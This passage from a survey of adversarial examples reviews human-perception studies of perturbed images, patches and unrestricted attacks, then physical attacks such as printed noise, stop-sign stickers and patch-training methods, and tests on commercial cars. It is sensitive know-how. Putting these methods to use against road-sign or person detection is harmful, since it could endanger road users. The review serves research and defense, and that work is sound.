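| $L_2$: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$: 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the $L_0$ study, a team member manually edited 75 handwritten digits, watching the classifier's output and trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784, slightly fewer than the automatic attack did. People were confident in their wrong answers, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale, so they apparently saw a different digit rather than a damaged one.

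For the photographs, a program kept the $L_\infty$ size of the change fixed and adjusted its pattern to produce a high or low structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares the local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images. People labelled 79% of the high-SSIM images correctly but only 36% of the low-SSIM ones. Their confidence in the low-SSIM images averaged about 3 out of 5, which suggests that the changes mostly confused people rather than making the images look like some other object.

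The budgets for the photographs were large. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues chose the $L_2$ distance of 6 because they found no published limit. They caution that their results don't show published adversarial images to be perceptible. The studies show what a norm permits, which may be much worse than what a typical attack produces. A budget small enough to exclude every image that misleads people might also exclude many that fool the classifier.

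Participants also had to choose a class when they couldn't tell what a picture showed. If everyone who failed to recognise a low-SSIM image in the $L_\infty$ study guessed at random among the ten classes, people recognised only about 29% of these images, and lucky guesses account for the rest of the 36%. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a later labelling study, also for MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which participants can press a "Cannot tell" button instead of guessing when a change has destroyed most of the picture. The study compares adversarial changes with random noise at several strengths. No participant sees the same underlying picture twice, so remembering one version can't help anyone label another.

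How long people can look may also matter. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) limited observers' viewing time, and their adversarial images misled people as well as classifiers. However, Sharif and colleagues say the changes in that experiment were larger than those in most attacks.

People notice ordinary adversarial noise in some images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes a test of M-Attack-V2, a perturbation attack on vision-language models, in which people saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also made more mistakes on the clean images at the smaller budget, which suggests that they were guessing more. A budget of 8/255 seems to hide most of this noise from people who see the image without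 the original beside it, even when they are looking for noise.

Replacing one measure of distance with another doesn't remove the difficulty. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found that under $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes), some MNIST digits of different classes were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. A 7 and a 9, for example, had an $L_2$ distance of only 3.21. SSIM has a similar problem. Sharif and colleagues report a score of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy. The horse and its slightly moved version scored 0.36.

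$L_\infty$ did better in Goodfellow's examples, because digits of different classes lay almost the maximum distance of 1 apart. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is well below that distance, but it isn't necessarily safe, because an attacker doesn't have to use digits from the dataset.

### Changes within the budget that alter the label

In an ordinary attack, the classifier changes its answer when it shouldn't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study the opposite mistake, in which the human label changes and the classifier's answer stays the same. They call such an image an invariance adversarial example. It starts from an original $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and it satisfies

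$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad o(x') \ne o(x), \qquad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $o$ is the human label. People must also see $x'$ as a definite class, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5 for people, while some classifiers trained to ignore small changes still answer "3".

The example shows why a classifier that ignores all changes up to some size can still make mistakes, whatever size is chosen. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a new human label. Norms don't match human judgments of similarity, so some larger change, such as a slight rotation, leaves the human label the same. A classifier that ignores changes only up to $\varepsilon^*$ may get the rotated picture wrong, while one that also ignores larger changes will get the picture with the new human label wrong.

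A perfect measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification problem. Under a perfect measure, any picture would be closer to every picture of its own class than to any picture of another class. Someone who had such a measure could classify every new picture correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving the new picture the label of the nearest example.

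They then looked for invariance examples on MNIST. For each digit, a program searched the training digits of other classes, rotating and shifting them slightly, to find the closest match. It then changed the original towards that match within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them untouched, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

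Under $L_0$, the program succeeded on 55% of digits, and its successful changes averaged about 26 pixels. With the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and hand editing on 26%. At 0.4, those rates rose to 37% and 88%. So even at 0.3, roughly a fifth or more of these digits could be changed into an image that people read as a different digit. The true share may be higher, since both methods could have missed some of these changes.

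Classifiers trained to resist perturbations did worst on these images. On images that the program had changed within a budget of 0.3 so that people labeled them differently, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to withstand changes of that size never did. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a 2019 classifier certified to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On digits edited by hand within that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees that the classifier keeps the original label, and people no longer considered that label correct for most of these images.

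The evidence for photographs is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues worked on MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had made classifiers resistant to large changes. They show an ImageNet photograph in which an $L_2$ change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. They also cite an $L_\infty$ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. These single examples don't show how many photographs could be changed this way. On CIFAR-10, the changes that altered human labels were about 25/255 or larger. Reusing the original label at 8/255 therefore looks reasonable, although no norm guarantees that the label still applies.

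### How visible patches are

People spot most patches easily, but some blend in much better than others. To test this, Bai and colleagues prepared 100 images. Half had one of the team's own patches, which imitate the surrounding photograph, and the other half had either one of Brown's patches, a PS-GAN patch, or no patch. Participants each chose one of five sets of 20 images and marked every image in which they noticed a synthetic patch. The researchers collected 102 anonymous answer sheets.

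In a separate study with 103 answer sheets, people compared four versions of an image and graded how natural each one looked, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Image | Marked as containing a patch | Average grade for looking natural |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 12.15% | 3.548 |
| Inconspicuous patch | 36.96% | 3.078 |
| PS-GAN patch | 89.90% | 1.912 |
| Brown's patch | 93.63% | 1.554 |

The inconspicuous patches were a large improvement, but people still marked them three times as often as untouched images. Some of those marks probably came from people who hadn't noticed the patch. If such people marked these images as often as untouched ones, then people noticed about 28% of the inconspicuous patches. The grades measure only relative quality, because each patch was graded against the other versions of the same image. An average near 3 means that the inconspicuous patch typically came second,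 ahead of two much cruder ones.

Bai and colleagues also used saliency maps, which are software estimates of where people will look. In their examples, the older patches appeared as bright squares on the maps and their own patches hardly appeared. This agrees with the answer sheets but adds little to them, because a saliency map is only a model of human attention.

Some patches are hard to notice even when the clean image is shown beside the altered one. *IAP* (2025), which shares its name with an earlier method by Bai and colleagues, describes an attack that chooses the patch's position and adjusts its pixels to make the change hard to see. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of images, one adversarial and one clean. They could mark either image, both or neither as adversarial. They identified the adversarial image in 4.2% of the pairs made with the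 new attack, compared with 94.5% for another attack, MPGD. The group was small, but most of them already knew about adversarial examples, so ordinary viewers would probably not have done better.

All of these people knew that the pictures they were looking at might contain a patch. None of the studies tested whether people become suspicious of a patched object in its real setting. Bai and colleagues stuck printed patches on street signs, but they recorded only how the classifier labelled photographs of the signs. A passer-by isn't searching for patches and may overlook one that a participant would mark. But a passer-by can also come closer and see the edge of the sticker, or may remember what the sign looked like before. Detection rates measured on a screen could therefore be too high or too low for passers-by.

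Sharif and colleagues recognise the same gap in their own work, giving the example of airport security staff who might notice a person wearing a disguise meant to mislead surveillance cameras. Asking people for a label doesn't show whether they would be suspicious, because they may recognise a person or an object correctly and still find it suspicious. Whether suspicion matters to a real attacker depends on who is watching.

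### Whether edited photographs look real

*SCOOTER* provides the most thorough test of unrestricted attacks on people. Its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example starts with a photograph $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker turns $x$ into $x'$ by a change that no pixel norm characterises. The result counts only if it meets three conditions:

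- The label that people most often give $x'$ is the same as the one they most often give $x$.
- The classifier gives $x'$ a different label.
- People's average ratings of how modified the images look satisfy $|\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]| \le \Delta$, where $R$ is the rating and $\Delta$ is a small tolerance.

The definition compares how realistic people rate an adversarial image with how realistic they rate images from the collection the originals came from. ImageNet contains many old, low-resolution pictures with poor lighting, so an adversarial image with the same faults can still qualify. The researchers' experiments on people tested only the rating condition.

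The study collected complete answers from 346 people, between 50 and 74 for each of six attacks. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test, since many of these attacks change colours, and find the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Each participant then rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 adversarial images made by a single attack, which gave 17,300 ratings of each type. The images appeared one at a time and were rated from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images served as attention checks.

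*SCOOTER* uses an equivalence test. The usual test, which checks whether two averages differ significantly, would be misleading here because a study that finds no significant difference may just be too small. The researchers assume that the averages differ by more than a chosen margin, and they call the images equivalent only if the data rule this out in both directions. They set the margin at 0.2 points after simulating 50 million groups of 50 participants for each of the first three attacks. The average rating of untouched photographs in these groups varied by up to about 0.19 from its overall value, so a gap smaller than 0.2 could reflect who happened to take part.

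All six attacks failed the test. The table also includes average ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers tried as a cheap substitute for people.

| Attack | People: adversarial images | People: untouched photographs | Gap | GPT-4o: adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.106 | 0.498 |
| ACA | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.870 | −0.628 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.984 | −0.905 |
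| DiffAttack | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.386 | −1.510 |
| cAdv | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.593 | −1.409 |
| NCF | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.716 | −1.502 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin, which leaves little doubt that the two sets of images look different, although failing an equivalence test doesn't prove this by itself. The gaps are averages for each attack, so some individual images may have passed as real.

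Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments were also less certain about the untouched photographs. They rated these originals lower and spent more than 8 seconds on each image, compared with about 6 to 7 seconds in the other experiments. The researchers take this as a further sign that these two attacks are harder to spot.

NCF fooled the classifier on 92.2% of photographs but received the lowest rating from people, while AdvPP received the highest rating but fooled the classifier on only 8.1%. The researchers conclude that success against the classifier doesn't correlate with how real the images look, but their figures look more like a trade-off. Among the five attacks other than cAdv, the more often an attack fooled the classifier, the lower people rated it. Six attacks are too few to establish a general rule, but nothing in these results suggests that a successful attack will also look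 convincing.

AdvPP's rating also comes from a small selection of pictures, because the attack produced only about 240 adversarial images from 2,966 photographs. It may have succeeded on the photographs that needed the least change, in which case the rating makes the method look better than it is.

### Automatic scores as a substitute for people

The researchers also compared people's ratings with eight automatic scores. When they combined the rankings from all eight, NCF came first and AdvPP fifth, almost the reverse of the human order. One score, the Fréchet distance, compares the features a neural network finds in two collections of images, and a lower number is supposed to mean a closer match. NCF scored 147 on this measure and AdvPP scored 1,865.

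The number of images may explain part of this result. The Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small collections, and there were about eleven times as many images from NCF as from AdvPP. Scores that judge one image at a time avoid this problem, but they also did poorly. TOPIQ was the best of 15 such scores that compare an altered image with its original. Its correlation with people's ratings rarely exceeded 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

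GPT-4o detected obvious changes more reliably than subtle ones. It gave negative ratings to 94.7% of NCF's images but only 29.5% of AdvPP's. Rating 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with people, so a researcher could use a model like this to reject crude attacks early. A good score from GPT-4o wouldn't show that an attack fools people, because it missed most of AdvPP's images, which people rated as modified on average.

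### How far the six failures can be generalised

*SCOOTER*'s classifier was harder to fool than an ordinary one, so the attacks may have needed larger and more visible edits. Against an undefended classifier, the same methods might produce images that people find more convincing.

The participants were also alert because they had just studied examples of modified pictures, half of the images they rated came from an attack, and correct answers could earn them a better place on a leaderboard. Someone scrolling through photographs online would be less suspicious. The results are strong evidence against the claim that images from these six attacks are indistinguishable from real photographs under scrutiny, but they don't show how often a casual viewer would notice an attack.

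### Why the figures can't be ranked against each other

The detection rates of 42% for noise, 37% for an inconspicuous patch and 4.2% for the newest patch come from different tasks, so they don't show that patches are now harder to see than perturbations. A person who notices nothing would score differently on each task. In Song and colleagues' test with pairs of digits, that person would score 50% by guessing. In the test in *IAP*, the same person could answer "both look clean" every time and score zero. In Bai and colleagues' study, people marked 12% of untouched images, and that rate would probably change with different instructions or images.

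The share of an attack's images that people detect can depend on the test, even at the same perturbation budget. When people judged each image as perturbed or clean, they flagged 42% of M-Attack-V2's images. In another test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the figure was only about 30%. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 most perturbed, although all 40 were adversarial. This fixed the average detection rate at 50%, whatever people noticed. M-Attack-V2's rate was lower partly because people selected images from AnyAttack, a cruder attack, 84% of the time.

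The ratings in *SCOOTER* also depend on which other images people see. Untouched photographs, for example, received lower ratings in two of the experiments. This makes close comparisons uncertain even within the study. SemanticAdv was rated slightly higher than ACA, but ACA had a smaller gap between its adversarial images and the untouched photographs. *SCOOTER* therefore advises against reading much into small differences between attacks.

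Song and colleagues' 88.8% and the 88% for Tramèr's hand-edited digits both describe how people labelled the images, but they measure different things. The first is the share of digits that people read as the attacker's intended class, and the second is the share that people no longer read as the original class. To compare the three kinds of attack fairly, researchers would have to make all the images from the same photographs and against the same classifier, and show them to similar groups of people under the same conditions. They would also have to ask about the label separately from whether the image looks altered.

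## Why patches are considered more practical on physical objects

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to change something in front of the camera, which is called a physical attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes patches as the most common way to carry one out. The usual explanation is that the image changes in several ways between the object and the classifier, and most of these changes damage faint noise more than a bold pattern.

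### From the printer to the classifier

The attacker first has to print the change. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that a printer can produce only certain colours and reproduces those with some error. Suppose the error is 10 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. A perturbation with a budget of 8 changes each value by at most 8, which is less than the error. In a patch whose dark and light areas differ by 200 levels, the same error is only 5% of the contrast.

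Distance then reduces the number of pixels the object fills. If a camera records 1,280 pixels across a 60° view, a road sign 75 cm wide is about 83 pixels wide in the picture from 10 metres away, but only 21 from 40 metres. At the greater distance, each camera pixel averages the colours of a larger area of the sign. If a perturbation raises one value by 8 and lowers its neighbour by 8, the two changes cancel once they fall on the same camera pixel. A patch made of large blocks of colour keeps its pattern from farther away, but eventually loses it too, because a 15 cm sticker on that sign shrinks from about 17 pixels wide at 10 metres to 4 at 40.

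Viewing angle has a similar effect in one direction. At 60° from straight on, a flat object appears half as wide, so a patch on it covers half as many pixels in the image. The patch's pattern looks squashed, as does any noise the attacker has printed.

Changes in lighting have a fairly small effect on faint perturbations. Dimming a picture by 30% reduces a change of 8 levels to 5.6 and a contrast of 200 to 140, so both shrink in proportion to everything else. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed the brightness and contrast of image files that already contained faint adversarial noise. This restored the correct label in fewer than 5% of cases for two of their three attack methods, and in fewer than 20% for the third.

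The camera's sensor adds random errors and may not register a very faint change. In the linear model from the section on perturbations, random errors mostly cancel, so they should barely affect the score. But when Kurakin and colleagues added blur, random noise or JPEG compression to image files altered by attacks that take many small steps, the classifier gave the correct label again in as many as 80 to 90% of cases. Those attacks probably relied on a more delicate combination of pixel values than the linear model allows for.

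Before an image is classified, software crops it and resizes it to fit the classifier's input. If the crop is off by a few pixels, every value in a perturbation lands on the wrong pixel. A patch trained at random positions still works after such a shift, although Karmon and colleagues found that a patch made for one exact position does not.

The case for patches on physical objects comes down to four claims:

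- Strong contrast survives this process better than faint noise does.
- An attacker usually controls one object, not the whole view.
- An attacker can optimise a patch for many views.
- One patch can work in many scenes.

The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Faint noise on paper

According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues were the first to show that adversarial images could work in the physical world. They altered whole photographs, rather than adding a patch, to fool Inception v3. They printed the clean and altered versions on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages with a phone. QR codes in the corners of each page let a program crop each picture, straighten it and restore its original size. The researchers didn't control the lighting or angle carefully, but they took all the photographs indoors, from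 roughly straight in front.

They measured how many attacks the process ruined with what they called the destruction rate. Let $C(x, y)$ be 1 if the classifier gives image $x$ its correct label $y$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T$ stand for printing, photographing and cropping. Then

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x_k, y_k)\,\big(1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\big)\,C(T(x'_k), y_k)}{\sum_k C(x_k, y_k)\,\big(1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\big)}.$$

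The destruction rate is the percentage of attacks successful on the image file that stop working once photographed. It leaves out images that the classifier mislabelled from the start. If 50 attacks work on file and the classifier correctly labels 20 of the resulting photographs, the destruction rate is 40%.

The table gives destruction rates for budgets from 2 to 16 levels. Each combination of method and budget had its own random sample of 102 photographs.

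| Method | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Many steps, any wrong label | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, least likely label | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Larger changes generally survived printing and photographing better, which supports the claim about contrast, but the attack method mattered at least as much. At a budget of 16, the attack aimed at the least likely label cut the classifier's accuracy to 1.0% on image files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. With FGSM, accuracy was 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues think longer searches, such as the one used in the first attack, find subtler patterns that a printer and camera easily spoil.

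A second experiment supports the same conclusion. It used only images that the classifier labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence before they were altered, and incorrectly with at least 80% confidence afterwards. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM at a budget of 16, but it rose for the many-step attacks, from 40.4% to 60.0% and from 72.2% to 87.5%, even though an attacker might expect high-confidence attacks to survive best.

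So faint noise can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, at least from close by. But the set-up made this easier, because the QR codes corrected most of the misalignment that would normally weaken a perturbation, and each printed picture filled the whole image given to the classifier. In the FGSM test at a budget of 16, the classifier also mislabelled about a fifth of the photographs of clean prints, so the attack did not cause all of the errors on the altered prints.

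### The same noise from further away

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a camera in a moving car captures a sign from many distances. They tested printed stop signs on YOLO, an object detector, which puts a labelled box around each object it finds in a picture instead of giving the whole picture one label, as a classifier does.

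They made adversarial versions of 100 cropped stop-sign photographs to fool YOLO, and of another 30 to fool a separate road-sign classifier. They deliberately used large perturbation budgets, including 51 levels for FGSM, more than three times Kurakin's largest. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which for such small prints corresponds to a few metres from a real sign. They ran YOLO on all the photographs, including those of signs made to fool the classifier, so the results don't show how well a printed attack on a classifier works against that classifier.

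| Made to fool | Method | Destroyed at 0.5 m | Destroyed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Many steps | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS, an older optimiser | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | FGSM | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Many steps | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 90% | 100% |

Five of the six attacks did worse from further away. The exception was FGSM against the classifier, which had produced a coarser pattern that Lu and colleagues suggest was easier to make out at a distance. That row is based on very few signs, though. YOLO found only 28% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres in the first set and 30% in the second, and the percentages in the table match counts taken over those prints alone. If the researchers calculated them that way, the 22% means two signs out of nine.

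Lu and colleagues also attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the others. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames. They wrote that the phenomenon might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone found images that stayed adversarial from most viewpoints.

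The researchers optimised each sign for a single view, so they did not try to find such images. They also admit that their attack on the detector wasted effort on irrelevant outputs. But the experiment does show a limit to what contrast alone can achieve. A change of 51 levels is easy to see, yet it still failed when the pattern was too fine for the camera to resolve.

### Stickers on a stop sign

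Eykholt and colleagues designed an attack for many viewpoints at about the same time. They began with what an attacker in the street can reach. Most perturbation attacks alter the background as well as the object, but nobody can repaint everything behind a road sign, and the background changes as the car moves. So they confined the change to the sign with a mask and minimised

$$\lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

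The mask $M_x$ marks where on the sign the attacker may apply the change $\delta$. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss for the target label $y^*$ over a collection $X^V$ of pictures of the sign. $T_i$ rotates and scales the change to match the sign in each picture. This is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), but the collection includes real photographs from different distances and angles as well as pictures altered by software. The researchers argue that software alone may miss some physical effects.

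They chose where to put the stickers in two stages. First they let the attack change the whole sign while penalising the $L_1$ size of the change, which concentrates it in a few places. Then they used a mask to limit the changes to those places and optimised again with an $L_2$ penalty. They shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

The test used a real stop sign and two classifiers that the researchers had built. With black and white stickers on the sign, one classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in 100% of photographs taken in the laboratory and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In the main example, it classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack on the other classifier succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames. The method can also work on other objects, as a single sticker made Inception v3 label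 a microwave as a phone.

These results are strong for an attacker who controls one object, but not all of them come from patches. In another version, the attackers covered the sign with a full-size printed poster and could alter any part of its surface. The poster attack succeeded in 100% of both the stationary and the driving tests on one of the classifiers. The attacker's limited reach is therefore a reason to keep the change on the object, though the change can cover the whole surface.

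Working on the object also has a drawback, because the attacker has to alter every object they want the classifier to get wrong. *Adversarial camera stickers* raises this objection and puts a sticker on the camera lens instead.

Eykholt and colleagues answered Lu's scepticism by pointing out that Lu had tested detectors, while their own attack was on classifiers. Lu and others replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers did not fool standard detectors. Both sides were right about the systems they tested, but Eykholt's classifiers were given pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first. Detectors are also more common than classifiers in self-driving vehicles, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Eykholt's team soon extended its method to the YOLO detector,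 and other researchers later fooled detectors with printed patches and posters.

### Training a patch for many views

Attackers often add two terms to the loss to prepare a patch for printing. The non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues adapted from an attack that printed patterns on eyeglass frames, is

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \ \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|,$$

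where $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the design and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. For each colour in the design, the attacker multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero and so is the product. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A grey of 0.5 adds 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0 to the score, while a grey of 0.7 adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Lowering the score pulls each colour towards one the printer can make.

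The other term, total variation, is a version of the smoothness penalty in Bai and colleagues' loss. For each pixel, Bagley and colleagues square its differences from the next pixel across and the next one down, add the squares and take the square root. They then sum the results over the whole patch. If black is 0 and white is 1, a checkerboard patch 100 pixels square scores about 14,100 when its squares are one pixel wide and about 1,750 when they are 10 pixels wide. Penalising total variation therefore favours larger areas of similar colour, which printers and cameras reproduce more accurately.

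In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested patches trained with all these aids on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. Each patch covered about a fifth of its object and was optimised from a single starting view to make a vision transformer classifier choose a particular wrong label. They printed each patch, stuck it to its object and took around 300 pictures per object from many positions. The attack succeeded in 45.26% of the pictures, but the rate varied widely with position.

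| Distance | Within 15° of straight on | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | not reported |

Beyond 3 metres, the patches worked less than half as often as they did at closer range from straight in front. The 66.89% doesn't fit the pattern. The mix of objects and camera positions may have differed between cells, which would also make the other figures less precise than they look.

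Yuan and Zhang compared these photographs with an easier and more common test, in which software rotates and rescales a flat copy of the patch and pastes it into a picture. For close views at more than 45°, this simulation predicted a success rate of 59.85%, but the real rate was 0.19%. Its overall prediction of 51.72% was much closer to the real overall rate. An average over many views can therefore hide a large range of positions from which a patch does nothing.

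Their own alternative is to build a three-dimensional computer model of the scene, attach the patch to the object in the model, and generate pictures from any position. The method predicted an overall success rate of 45.96%, which was almost exactly right, partly because overestimates in some positions offset underestimates in others. For views from straight ahead at more than 3 metres, it predicted 42.17%, but the actual rate was 24.70%. The researchers therefore rely on the method mainly at short and medium distances.

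They used it to test which of the aids helps when attacking classifiers, in 59 scenes with everyday objects. Without EOT, a patch almost never worked away from its starting view. Strong EOT considerably widened the range of positions where a patch worked, but even stronger transformations brought no consistent further gain. Nearly all the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scale and perspective. Training only on blurred, noisy or compressed pictures achieved almost nothing.

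The non-printability score made hardly any difference, and total variation made only a small one. Penalising strong colours in the patch didn't shrink the range much either, which seems to count against the claim that patches are robust because of their contrast. But these pictures came from a computer model and were never printed, so they can't show whether printable colours help with printing, or whether printing errors weaken a muted patch more, as Shao's simulated colour errors suggest.

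EOT isn't exclusive to patches, but a patch has more room than a perturbation for the larger changes that it requires.

In a further test on 28 driving scenes, Yuan and Zhang tried to make two object detectors miss road signs. The patches worked from some positions, but their effect faded faster than it did with everyday objects, and faster in some directions than in others. A car passes a roadside sign on one side only, so a small change of position can improve or worsen the view of the patch.

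### Keeping a patch effective at a distance

Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches that fool person detectors from a distance. At every training step, a program sorts the patch's pixels into groups of neighbours with similar colours and gives each group its average colour. The attacker then adjusts the patch to make the grouped version more effective. The resulting patch has flat areas with sharp borders, so a distant camera has less fine detail to blur.

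The patches worked well on image files. The researchers used average precision to measure how reliably the detector YOLOv2 found people, and set its score on clean pictures to 100. A patch of random pixels lowered the score to 92.23, an older adversarial patch to 24.97, and the better of two new patches to 16.28.

For the physical test, the researchers showed each patch on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away. Using a screen avoided printing errors and let them swap patches without moving anything else, which made the comparison between patches unusually fair. The new patches beat the older one at most distances. All the patches generally became less effective as the camera moved back, but with large, irregular jumps that the researchers attribute to lighting and the camera. The detector also became worse at finding distant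 cut-outs without an adversarial patch, so a missed person at 9 metres isn't necessarily due to the patch.

When real people moved and turned, both the new patch and the older one failed to fool the detector in most cases. Bagley and colleagues also filmed the patches to try them against detectors not used in training, but they describe the results as not good enough to report.

### One patch for many scenes

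Brown and colleagues built their patch to work in any scene, and it did so on image files. The tests on real objects are much narrower. Eykholt's stickers were made for a particular stop sign, and Yuan and Zhang made a new patch for each object.

The street test by Bai and colleagues also used a separate patch for every sign. The five signs were three pedestrian warnings, a speed limit of 15 and a no-entry sign. They trained each patch on a single photograph of its sign, taken from straight in front at 1 metre, and included a non-printability term in the loss. They then photographed each sign with and without its printed patch stuck on, from five angles up to 30° to either side and from 1, 2 and 3 metres, which gave 75 photographs with patches and 75 without.

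The attackers had full access to the classifier, Inception v3. It correctly labelled 67 of the 75 clean photographs (89.3%) and 34 of the 75 patched ones (45.3%). A second set of patches, designed to make it output "pole", did so in 26 of the 75 photographs (34.7%).

The untargeted patches caused a net increase of 33 mistakes in 75 photographs, or 44%. On image files, the same method had fooled the same classifier 99.58% of the time. Success from several angles is still impressive for a patch trained on one photograph. But the 75 photographs show only five signs, and drivers are normally farther than 1 metre from a sign. The correct label for every photograph was also the same, "traffic sign", so the experiment doesn't show that a patch could make the classifier mistake one kind of sign for another.

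### Tests on commercial cars

An attacker in the street rarely knows which vision model a car uses. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. These cars have to find signs as well as recognise them, so the results apply to detection rather than plain classification.

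The researchers tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They made two versions of each attack and tried them on every kind of sign each car could recognise, which was a stop sign, a 25 mph speed limit sign or both. That came to 30 combinations, with three drives for each. All the cars recognised the clean signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car also recognised the altered sign every time.

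The other two combinations, both attacks on the stop sign with the same car, worked in all three drives. This was better than the original papers had led the researchers to expect. None of the attacks hid the speed limit sign from that car, or either kind of sign from the other three cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tested them on models other than those used in training.

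Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the inventors had not published their code. Poor copies don't seem to explain the failures, since the rebuilt attacks had success rates close to the original ones or higher on the kind of model each was made for. The driving conditions were also easy for the attackers, with bright sun, an empty rooftop car park and a speed of 5 mph.

The researchers suspect that the cars' memory is partly responsible. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car might detect it. If the attack works nine times out of ten and the car has ten independent chances, the sign stays hidden in only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of drives. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't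 there needs only one false detection, so even a 10% success rate per chance is enough in about 65% of drives. Real video frames resemble each other, so the chances aren't independent and the true figures would be less extreme.

Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for this kind of memory, and the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the detector's internals. However, memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on the road, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has memory for stop signs.

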